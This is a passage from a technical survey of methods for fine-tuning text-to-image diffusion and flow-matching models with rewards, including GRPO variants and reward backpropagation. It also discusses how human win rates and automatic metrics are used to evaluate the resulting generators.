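Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. They measured efficiency by wall-clock time when training on a single reward, with 10 sampling steps for both methods.

Another difference in the comparison was that Flow-GRPO used classifier-free guidance, a common way to improve image quality, and DiffusionNFT didn't. With guidance, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the predictions. This roughly doubles the computation. Black and colleagues had found guidance during training necessary when a generator repeatedly trains on its own guided samples. DiffusionNFT avoids a mismatch between sampling and training by omitting guidance from both.

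Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores only 0.24 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 with it. DiffusionNFT raised the score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, but slightly more than half of that gain only made up for the missing guidance. Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95 from the higher starting point. A fairer comparison starts both methods without guidance:

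| Reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 iterations | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text in the image | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

DiffusionNFT still needs fewer iterations than the other method in every row, between a half and about a seventh as many. An iteration may take longer in one method than in the other, so these ratios can't replace the wall-clock figures, but they suggest that some of the 25-fold gain came from doing without guidance. The smallest saving is on PickScore, the only reward in the table that comes from human preferences.

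Zheng and colleagues also trained one generator on five rewards in stages. After 1,700 iterations, it scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text and 23.80 on PickScore. It roughly matched the best of three separate Flow-GRPO models on GenEval and text, and beat all three on PickScore. Its ImageReward score, which wasn't among the training rewards, rose to 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original generator with guidance.

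### Reusing images

Many methods soon followed Flow-GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since mid-2025 and a spread from images to video, 3D objects and speech. Much of the work on images is about making sampling more efficient or identifying which denoising steps contributed to a good result.

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round, including rare successes on difficult prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best ones, with at most one per prompt, and gradually lowers the recorded rewards of old entries so that newer images replace them. When a stored prompt comes up again, the stored image takes one place in the group, so a group of 24 has 23 new images. Even if every new attempt fails, the group includes one success to learn from.

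A stored image came from an earlier generator, $p_{\mathrm{off}}$, and the importance weights have to allow for that. The obvious correction puts $p_{\mathrm{off}}$ in the denominator of $\rho_t$. Clipping then limits the distance from a generator many updates in the past, and it discarded more than 40% of the stored samples. Zhang and colleagues leave $\rho_t$ alone and multiply the whole clipped expression by a separate factor for the complete path:

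$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{off}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

With this change, clipping discarded only 11.8%.

The product can become extreme at the last denoising steps, where the noise is tiny. Suppose the two generators' means differ by 0.01 for one pixel and the sampler drew a value exactly at the old mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probabilities differ by a factor of 1.005. With a standard deviation of 0.005, they differ by a factor of 7.4 for that pixel alone. OP-GRPO therefore uses the stored path only for the earlier steps and reruns the final ones with the current generator.

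On average, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance with 34.2% of the training steps. With PickScore as the reward, it scored 23.27 after 720 steps, compared with 22.19 for Flow-GRPO, and its best score was 23.64, compared with Flow-GRPO's 23.32. However, Zhang and colleagues found that training with a larger share of stored images sped up learning but made training less stable, and sometimes made it diverge.

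### Credit for individual steps

Flow-GRPO gives every step of a path the same advantage, a weakness Liang and colleagues criticised in Diffusion-DPO. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, tried to measure how often this is wrong. They compared paths for 400 prompts, using SPO's step-aware scorer to rate individual steps. Of the steps it rated better, 37% belonged to the path with the worse final image, and of those it rated worse, 44% belonged to the path with the better one. Luo and colleagues call this approximately half, but it is closer to two in five. The scorer's ratings are also uncertain, because it was trained on labels copied from finished images.

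Group chunking policy optimization (GCPO) joins consecutive steps into chunks and treats each chunk as a single action. The chunk's ratio is the geometric mean of its steps' ratios. If two steps have ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, the chunk's ratio is $\sqrt{1.2 \times 0.9} = 1.04$. GCPO clips this smoothed ratio, which dampens fluctuations caused by wrongly credited steps, but it doesn't try to assign credit more accurately. Chunk boundaries depend on how fast the image is changing, so that steps with similar rates of change stay together.

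The gains on standard benchmarks are small. With FLUX.1 Dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow matching model, GCPO scored 0.69 on GenEval, compared with 0.67 for Flow-GRPO and 0.66 for the model before this training. Flow-GRPO had earlier raised a GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 with GenEval's own rules as the reward. Luo and colleagues used CLIP as the reward instead, and Flow-GRPO gained only 0.01 on FLUX.1 Dev. A black-box method can raise almost any score, but the improvement may not extend far beyond what that score measures.

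Other methods weight the steps differently. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TempFlow-GRPO has the highest reported GenEval score in the GRPO family on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scored 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. The survey also lists AWM, which applies advantages to the ordinary flow matching loss and reportedly matches Flow-GRPO's performance 8 to 24 times faster. Like DiffusionNFT, AWM doesn't use step probabilities.

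### Generators that need only a few steps

Many developers now want generators that finish an image in one to four steps. MeanFlow models do this by predicting the average velocity $u$ over an interval from $t$ down to $s$, so that one long jump, $x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,u$, replaces many short steps. The jump is deterministic, so it doesn't provide the step probabilities that a policy gradient needs. DiffusionNFT doesn't need them, but its loss requires the velocity at a single moment.

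Huang and colleagues convert one into the other. The distance covered, $(t-s)\,u$, is the integral of the velocity over the interval, and differentiating both with respect to $t$ gives

$$v(x_t,t) = u(x_t,s,t) + (t-s)\,\frac{d}{dt}\,u(x_t,s,t)$$

MeanFlowNFT inserts the network's average velocity into the right side of the formula, estimates the derivative from small differences, and applies the DiffusionNFT loss to the resulting $v$. Training improves the average velocity through this formula, and the generator keeps its fast sampler. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it did better on six of eight metrics than earlier few-step generators trained with reinforcement learning. On the VBench video benchmark, it scored 84.33 with four steps, while LongCat-Video, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 82.57 with 50.

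## The case for backpropagating through a differentiable reward

A policy-gradient method uses only one number from each image, its reward. If PickScore gives one picture 20.4 and another 21.2, training can favour the second, but the scores don't show what was wrong with the first. Because the reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can also compute how the score would change with each of the 786,432 colour values in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. This takes only a few times as long as computing the score.

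Many researchers share Clark and colleagues' objection to discarding this information. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, point out that earlier methods fit a differentiable reward model to people's choices, then use noisy estimates instead of its gradient. The difficulty is propagating the gradient from the image back to the generator's weights.

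### From the score back to the weights

Write one sampling step as $x_{t-1} = f_\theta(x_t,c,t)$, so that the finished image $x_0$ is the result of $T$ such steps. Backpropagation starts with the gradient of the score at the finished image, $g_0 = \partial r/\partial x_0$, and carries it back one step at a time:

$$g_t = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}, \qquad \frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}$$

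The matrix $\partial x_{t-1}/\partial x_t$ is the step's Jacobian, which describes how each value in the cleaner image depends on each value in the noisier one. The second formula adds up the weights' effect on the score through each step. If the generator works on latents, the gradient must also pass through the decoder.

For example, a flow matching model might have one pixel $x$, one weight $\theta = 0.8$, velocity $\theta x$, and two steps of length 0.5. Each step subtracts $0.5\,\theta x$ from the pixel, so noise of 1 becomes 0.6 and then 0.36. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness, the last step contributes $-0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 = -0.6$ to the gradient with respect to $\theta$. Going back through that step multiplies $g$, the score's gradient with respect to the pixel, by $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, which reduces it from 2 to 1.2. The first step then contributes $-0.5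 \times 1 \times 1.2 = -0.6$. The total is −1.2, so training should lower $\theta$ to raise the score.

The calculation used the values 1 and 0.6 from the forward run. For a real network, it needs the output of every layer at every step (the activations), and storing them exhausts memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the memory use of ordinary Stable Diffusion training at about 20 GB for one image. Fifty sampling steps would need about 1 TB.

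### ReFL: a single late step

Xu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, avoided the problem by backpropagating through only one step. Their method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), starts denoising on a 40-step schedule without storing activations. It stops at a random step among the last ten and runs the network once more, this time keeping the activations. It then skips the remaining steps and uses the predicted noise to jump directly to an estimate of the finished image:

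$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

ImageReward scores the decoded estimate, and the gradient passes back through the scorer, the decoder and that single run of the network.

ReFL stops late because scores from early denoising steps are a poor guide to image quality. Xu and colleagues generated several images for one prompt from different starting noise and scored the estimate $\hat x_0$ at every step. All the scores were low up to step 15. Some good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good images from bad ones only after about step 30. This is partly because the scorer was trained on finished images and is of little use on blurry estimates. The latent reward registers described earlier largely avoid this problem because they were trained on noisy latents.

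Xu and colleagues chose the step at random because training only on the last step was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues later got good results by training on the last step alone, and it is unclear why the results differ.

ReFL also has to keep the generator from overfitting to the scorer, so each round of training includes an update with the ordinary denoising loss from pre-training, computed on captioned web images, and the reward loss has a weight of only 0.001. The denoising loss serves a similar purpose to a KL penalty, but it ties the generator to real images instead of to its own earlier output.

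For the human evaluation, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and three other methods, all using ImageReward. Dataset filtering trains on good and bad images but adds the label "Weird image" to the bad ones. Reward weighting multiplies each image's loss by its reward. RAFT repeatedly generates images and trains on the best. Annotators ranked the methods' images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones. The table shows how often each method beat the original generator.

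| Method | Real users' prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

In direct comparisons, ReFL beat reward weighting 67% of the time, one round of RAFT 60% of the time, and dataset filtering 52% of the time. With 466 prompts, the 52% result is too close to 50% to show a difference. The study therefore supports ReFL over reward weighting much more firmly than over dataset filtering. It did not include a policy gradient method.

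### DRaFT and AlignProp: fitting the whole chain into memory

Within weeks of each other in 2023, Clark and colleagues (DRaFT) and Prabhudesai and colleagues (AlignProp) backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps. Both methods use the same two techniques to save memory.

One is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

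If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 1,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. In AlignProp, LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000. But memory use only halved, to about 500 GB, because backpropagation still needed the activations.

Gradient checkpointing avoids keeping the network's activations in memory for every step. The program stores only the noisy latent at the start of each step. During the backward pass, it works from the last step to the first, rerunning the network for one step at a time and discarding the activations once it has used them. This reduced AlignProp's memory use to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU, but roughly doubled the computation per update.

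Once memory was no longer an obstacle, training with the full gradient still worked poorly. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that within two epochs the generator was making the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew rapidly with the number of steps. The Jacobians of the steps multiply, so if each of 50 steps enlarges the gradient by a factor of 1.2, it grows about 9,000-fold, which makes it too large to be useful alongside the gradient from the last step. Capping the gradient's size helped but did not fully solve the problem.

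Both groups therefore truncate backpropagation. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$ sampling steps, and Clark and colleagues found that $K = 1$ used computing time most efficiently. Their DRaFT-LV variant makes the gradient for $K = 1$ less noisy. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it in one step and scores the result, then repeats this and sums the gradients. Two repetitions made training about twice as efficient and added only roughly 10% more computation, because sampling the original image had already taken 50 runs of the network.

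AlignProp instead draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update, so early steps sometimes receive a gradient. With HPSv2 as the reward, this gave an average score of 3.30 after 100 epochs, compared with 3.14 for a fixed $K$ of 10 and 2.91 for $K = 1$. This contradicts Clark and colleagues' finding that backpropagating through fewer steps works better. Each group measured the reward it had trained on.

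Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images, collecting 500 responses per question. The workers preferred the quality of AlignProp's image to that of Stable Diffusion 1.5's in 79.2% of cases and to that of ReFL's in 71.2%. They judged AlignProp's image more consistent with the prompt in 65.6% and 65.0% of cases, respectively. People evidently saw some of what the scorer rewarded, more in image quality than in prompt alignment.

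### Adjoint matching: aiming for a distribution

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp train the generator to produce images with high scores. The standard objective also has a KL penalty, so its ideal solution is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) used the reward's gradient to target that distribution exactly, which required correcting a flaw in the usual way of applying the penalty.

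Summing the KL over the sampling steps compares the two generators' paths from the same starting noise. The solution can therefore favour better images among those each starting point can lead to, but it can't favour better starting points. Suppose the sampler is deterministic and two equally likely starting points lead to images with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. At β = 1, the ideal generator would make the better image 69% of the time. But the penalty prevents either starting point from leading to a different image, so the generator still makes the better one 50% of the time.

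The remedy is to add so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this a memoryless schedule and prove that fine-tuning needs it if the generator is to produce the right distribution under any sampler afterwards. For a straight-line flow matching model, the noise level is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

This schedule has the same form as Flow-GRPO's, but with $a = \sqrt2$, about twice the value at which Flow-GRPO trained fastest. After training, the generator can go back to sampling without noise.

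The second idea replaces backpropagation into the weights through the whole chain with a separate regression problem for each step. The generator samples a path, and the program computes the reward gradient at the finished image. It then carries this gradient back along the path through the frozen reference model, which gives a signal $g_t$ at each noise level. With β absorbed into the reward, the loss trains the velocity towards a fixed target:

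$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{4}{\sigma_t^2}\,\Big\|\,v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \Big(v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t) - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,g_t\Big)\Big\|^2$$

At $t = 0.5$, $\sigma_t^2$ is 2. If the reference velocity for a pixel is 0.8 and $g_t$ is 0.1, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the score, the target velocity is 0.7. Sampling subtracts the velocity, so the lower value makes the pixel brighter. Because the path and the signal are treated as constants, the program can compute each step's weight update separately.

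Backpropagating the signal through the reference model instead of the generator being trained omits terms that average zero at the optimum. Until training reaches the optimum, the update differs from the true gradient of the objective. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is still the only stationary point of the expected loss. In their experiments, the method also improved scores from preference models it had not trained on, while keeping the images varied. However, the guarantee concerns the distribution defined by the reward model, so it does not protect against a reward model that mispredicts what people like.

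VGG-Flow, a later method, avoids backpropagating through the sampling steps. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), it trains another network to estimate the value of a noisy image and uses that network's gradient to correct the reference model's velocity.

### Do early steps need their own gradient?

Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off AlignProp's LoRA weights during different parts of sampling and found that the early steps mostly affected what the picture showed, while the late steps mostly affected its fine detail. A method that trains only on late steps might therefore improve texture and style without fixing a badly arranged scene. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), backpropagating through the full chain gives an unbiased gradient but needs too much memory for large models, while DRaFT-K's shortened chain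 gives the earlier steps no guidance from the reward.

Clark and colleagues have a partial answer. Every sampling step uses the same weights, so an update computed at the last step also changes the earlier ones. When they used the trained LoRA weights for only part of the sampling process, they found that the early steps had also adapted and mattered for the result. Training on scorers that compare the image with the prompt could also improve content. For "a raccoon washing dishes", a DRaFT-LV model almost always drew the scene correctly, while the original generator did so less than half the time. But an update that helps the last step may not help the first.

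Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found a way to train on early steps directly. ReFL can't do so because its one-step estimate is too poor when the latent is mostly noise. Their method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished image and adds noise that the program has recorded, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ in the straight-line case. Subtracting the recorded noise would recover the image perfectly. Direct-Align subtracts most of it and lets the network's guess supply only a small share δ:

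$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \delta\,\epsilon_\theta - (t-\delta)\,\epsilon}{1-t} = x_0 + \frac{\delta}{1-t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

At 95% noise, an ordinary one-step estimate multiplies the network's error by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. With δ = 0.025, the factor is 0.5, so the scorer receives a recognisable picture. However, the gradient then measures how a slightly different guess would alter an existing picture, rather than how an early step affects the image that sampling would produce.

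Shen and colleagues combine this with a new reward, semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO). They score the same image twice, once with a desired phrase added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, such as "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". For a scorer like CLIP, with $C_1$ and $C_2$ as the embeddings of the two prompts, the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{SRPO}}(x) = E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2)$$

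Any feature that raises the score equally under both prompts, such as a reddish tint, cancels out. In practice, the method applies the reward and the penalty at different noise levels.

Shen and colleagues tested the methods on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the scorer. They implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves. Five trained annotators per prompt rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The table gives the percentage of images rated "excellent" and one automatic score.

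| Generator | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | ImageReward | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 1.115 | – |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.195 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 1.178 | 24 |
| Direct-Align alone | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 1.223 | 16 |
| Direct-Align with SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 1.118 | 5.3 |

Direct-Align alone got the highest ImageReward score, but annotators found its images less realistic than the original generator's. Training the early steps was therefore not enough to improve realism. The big improvement came from adding the relative reward, which hardly changed the ImageReward score. The researchers had also chosen phrases that asked for realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, so part of the improvement came from those phrases and not from the preference pairs used to train the scorer.

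### Leaps and replayed paths

Direct-Align avoids the chain of steps altogether. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep a shortened version of it. Their program samples a complete path without storing activations and picks two random times on it, $k$ and $j$, with $k > j$. It then covers the same distance in two leaps:

$$\hat x_j = x_k - (k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k), \qquad \hat x_0 = x_j - j\,v_\theta(x_j)$$

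The leaps land near the latents on the real path but not exactly on them. LeapAlign therefore uses the real latents as values and the leaps only for computing derivatives. The scorer sees the finished image, and the gradient can reach any step at the memory cost of two. Let $D_k$ and $D_j$ be the derivatives of the two velocities with respect to the weights, each with its input held fixed, and let $J$ be the derivative of the second velocity with respect to its input. The derivative of the finished image then has three parts:

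$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} = -j\,D_j \;-\; (k-j)\,D_k \;+\; j(k-j)\,J\,D_k$$

The last part, the nested gradient, accounts for the first leap's effect on the second leap's input. In the one-pixel example, with $k = 1$ and $j = 0.5$, the parts are −0.3, −0.5 and +0.2. Their sum, −0.6, times the score's slope of 2 gives the correct total of −1.2. DRTune, an earlier method, drops the nested gradient to prevent exploding gradients, which would give −1.6. LeapAlign shrinks the nested gradient instead, and halving it gives −1.4.

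A long leap can miss the real path by a wide margin, and the gradient then applies to a different image from the one scored. LeapAlign gives such leaps less weight, but Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, observed that the reward could still collapse during training when the miss was very large. Their alternative, FlowBP, has three versions. FlowBP-Sparse replays the recorded path exactly and recomputes a random selection of its velocities with gradients. FlowBP-Bridge adds one nested gradient between two halves of the path. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but uses several recorded velocities to make each one more accurate.

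Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with each method, using HPSv2.1 as the reward:

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.302 | 22.59 | 63.3% |
| ReFL | One late step | 0.393 | 23.69 | 65.9% |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.390 | 23.63 | 68.3% |
| DRTune | Several, early and late | 0.392 | 23.67 | 66.8% |
| LeapAlign | Two, anywhere | 0.406 | 23.62 | 67.4% |
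| FlowBP-Bridge | Several, anywhere | 0.412 | 23.80 | 68.8% |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Several, anywhere | 0.413 | 23.78 | 69.9% |

Sending the gradient to early steps seems to help, but less than it should if those steps need their own gradient to get the layout right. On GenEval, where the difference should appear, DRaFT-LV beats both DRTune and LeapAlign even though it trains only on the last step. FlowBP-Bridge has a clear lead on positions, however, with 27.3% compared with 23.3% for DRaFT-LV and 17.8% for the original generator. On PickScore, ReFL achieves about nine-tenths of the best method's gain. All of these figures come from automatic scorers.

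### Scores without a usable gradient

Backpropagation can't use a person's click or a written verdict, and it can't pass through a generator that samples discrete tokens. Supporters reply that many scores have a smooth substitute. To train for small files, for example, Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and minimised the difference between each image and its compressed copy. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes attempts to train a surrogate network to imitate a score that has no gradient. But a surrogate introduces its own errors, and a substitute may reward something slightly different from the original score.

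The restriction matters less for reward models fitted to human preference pairs. Liang and colleagues trained successfully with the large HPSv3 and with the smaller PickScore and HPSv2.1.

### A gradient towards the scorer's mistakes

A reward gradient shows the quickest way to raise the score, whether or not the picture gets better. For example, Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like fur, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. A preference model may have similar weaknesses, and backpropagation will find them efficiently.

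Supporters have proposed several safeguards. The simplest is to stop rewarding an image once its score reaches a threshold λ, which LeapAlign does with the loss $\max(0, \lambda - r)$. This only helps if images can score that high. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.55 for HPSv2.1, but none of their FLUX.1-dev models averaged more than 0.42, so for a typical image, minimising the loss was the same as maximising the reward.

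Clark and colleagues preferred to correct the problem after training. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a generator between the original and the trained one, and they found this worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. Scaling the weights lets a developer look at the images and choose how much of the training's effect to keep, though it doesn't separate the real improvements from the false ones.

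In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty works well when combined with the reward's gradient at each step. Their method, SQDF, denoises a noisy latent by one step, then predicts the final image with a consistency model (a network trained to jump from any noise level to a clean image). It backpropagates the score through the prediction and that one step, giving less weight to early steps, where predictions are less reliable. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores but lost much of their prompt alignment and variety, while SQDF preserved more of both at comparable rewards.

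Clark and colleagues also see a benefit in finding a reward model's flaws quickly, since developers can't fix it until they know where it fails.

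## How human raters and win rates measure the result

Researchers have people compare a generator's images with another generator's to check whether the images have improved or only their reward scores have. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters chose one generator's image over the other's. Interpreting it requires knowing which images the researchers showed, what they asked the raters, and how many independent comparisons they collected.

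### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers should choose the prompts before they see any images, because generators have different strengths. Arena, a company that runs public comparisons of AI models, ranked Qwen-Image-2512 thirteenth overall in January 2026 but sixth for portraits. Kirstain and colleagues recommend using prompts that real users wrote. The standard alternative, captions from the MS-COCO photo collection, describes everyday scenes, but people often want images of things that can't be photographed.

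Each generator should make one image per prompt, and raters should see that image regardless of its quality, because selection alone can produce a high win rate. Kirstain and colleagues used a single generator to make 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompts. Raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to a random image the generator had made from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time.

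Raters shouldn't know which generator made which image, and the left-right order should be random for every pair. If raters with no preference choose the left image 55% of the time, a generator that always appears on the left can gain up to five percentage points in win rate.

The question raters are asked also affects the result. For *BAFIS* (2026), participants voted separately on image quality, prompt match and bias in 459 comparisons, and the generators' standing changed with the question. FLUX.1-dev led on image quality, where voters marked DALL·E 3 down. The wording of a question about quality matters too. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated,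 but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the photograph of the face they found more attractive above the other photograph. The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028) but appeared with both, and a generator's mistakes can't explain it because no generator made the photographs.

If raters can declare a tie, researchers have to say how they count ties. In Liang and colleagues' study, for example, SPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 52.8% to 27.1%, and the rest were ties. SPO's win rate is 52.8% if only outright wins count, 62.9% if a tie counts as half a win, and 66.1% if ties are excluded.

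If several people judge each pair, researchers can report how often the raters agree, which helps to interpret a win rate near 50%. High agreement means that each generator makes the clearly better image for about half the prompts, while agreement near 50% means that people can hardly choose between the images.

### The DMPO study

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed some of these rules in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. Their method, DMPO, trains on preference pairs, as DPO does. According to their analysis, DMPO concentrates the generator's output on what people like most, whereas Diffusion-DPO spreads it over everything they like.

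Li and colleagues drew 100 prompts from three test sets and had six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 each make one image per prompt. Raters compared the DMPO version's images with those from the original model and from versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning, Diffusion-DPO, DSPO and Diffusion-KTO, which learns from separate good and bad images instead of pairs. Two or three people judged each of the 500 resulting pairs without knowing the source of the images, for a reported total of 1,500 judgments. They chose which image they preferred for the prompt, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which matched the text better. Li and colleagues report that DMPO beat the other five on all three questions.

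The separate questions are a strength because they prevent a gain in visual appeal from being counted as a gain in prompt alignment. But Li and colleagues don't mention a tie option or randomized left-right order, and they report no rater agreement rate or confidence intervals. They also use only 100 pairs for each baseline.

The study supports the claim that people prefer DMPO's images to those of other methods that learn from human feedback without a reward model, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It can't show how DMPO compares with reinforcement learning or backpropagation through a reward, since it included neither. It also can't show that the advantage carries over to better generators, because Li and colleagues used only automatic scorers to compare results for the SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium models they trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks last of 165 generators on Artificial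 Analysis' public *Text to Image Leaderboard*, whose newest entries date from September 2026.

### How many comparisons a result needs

Suppose raters choose a generator's image in 57% of 500 independent comparisons. For a win rate $p$ from $n$ comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.57 \pm 0.043$$

or 52.7% to 61.3%. The generator is probably better than its rival, but the advantage could be tiny or substantial. With 100 comparisons, the number of pairs for each rival in the DMPO study, the interval would run from 47.3% to 66.7% and include an even contest.

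Leaderboards usually express the same information as a difference in Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess:

$$\text{Elo difference} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Elo differences are Bradley–Terry score differences in different units. A 57% win rate corresponds to a difference of 49 Elo points, and the interval above runs from roughly 20 to 80 points. The score gap of 0.8 in the earlier example, which gave the better image a 69% chance of winning, corresponds to 139 points.

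Before starting a study, researchers can work out how many comparisons they need. If the true win rate is $p$, the number that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Elo difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
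| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

A study with a few hundred comparisons can detect a clear improvement but will usually miss a slight one. If it finds no significant difference, the two generators may still differ.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent, and repeated ratings of one pair are not. If the first rater prefers the image without the extra finger, the second probably will too. With $n$ pairs and $m$ raters for each, the judgments are worth about

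$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' answers on the same pair. If two raters agree with probability $A$, then $\rho = 1 - (1-A)/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$. At a win rate of 57% and 65% agreement, about what ImageReward's annotators achieved, $\rho$ is 0.29. Three judgments on each of 500 pairs are then worth about 950 independent ones. If the raters always agreed, they would be worth only 500.

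The pairs in the DMPO study are also not independent. DMPO made one image per prompt, and each image appears in five pairs, so an image that happens to be poor can lose all five. The win rate pooled over the 500 pairs therefore comes from only 100 prompts. A bootstrap can draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, keep every judgment for each prompt drawn, and recalculate the win rate. The spread of win rates over thousands of draws gives a confidence interval that accounts for this dependence. For a fixed number of judgments, adding prompts narrows the interval more than adding raters does.

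### Automatic stand-ins for raters

Human studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a generator, so most papers rely mainly on automatic measures. The older standard is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network to turn each picture into a list of features, then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features between real and generated images:

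$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower value means that the two sets look more alike. FID ignores the prompts and can't rate a single image.

Kirstain and colleagues compared FID and PickScore with human rankings. They ran three generators at three strengths of classifier-free guidance, nine settings in all, and had friends and colleagues rank the nine images for each of 100 MS-COCO captions. The win rates implied by PickScore correlated at 0.917 with those from the human rankings. For FID the correlation was −0.900, so the settings people liked best tended to have the worst FID. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance is the cause. Strong guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but less similar to the ordinary photographs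 in MS-COCO.

The −0.900 correlation may not apply to generators that all run at sensible settings, because the nine settings behind it varied guidance so much. Xu and colleagues compared six generators and found a correlation of 0.09 between FID and human judgment, which makes FID uninformative but not inversely related to what people prefer.

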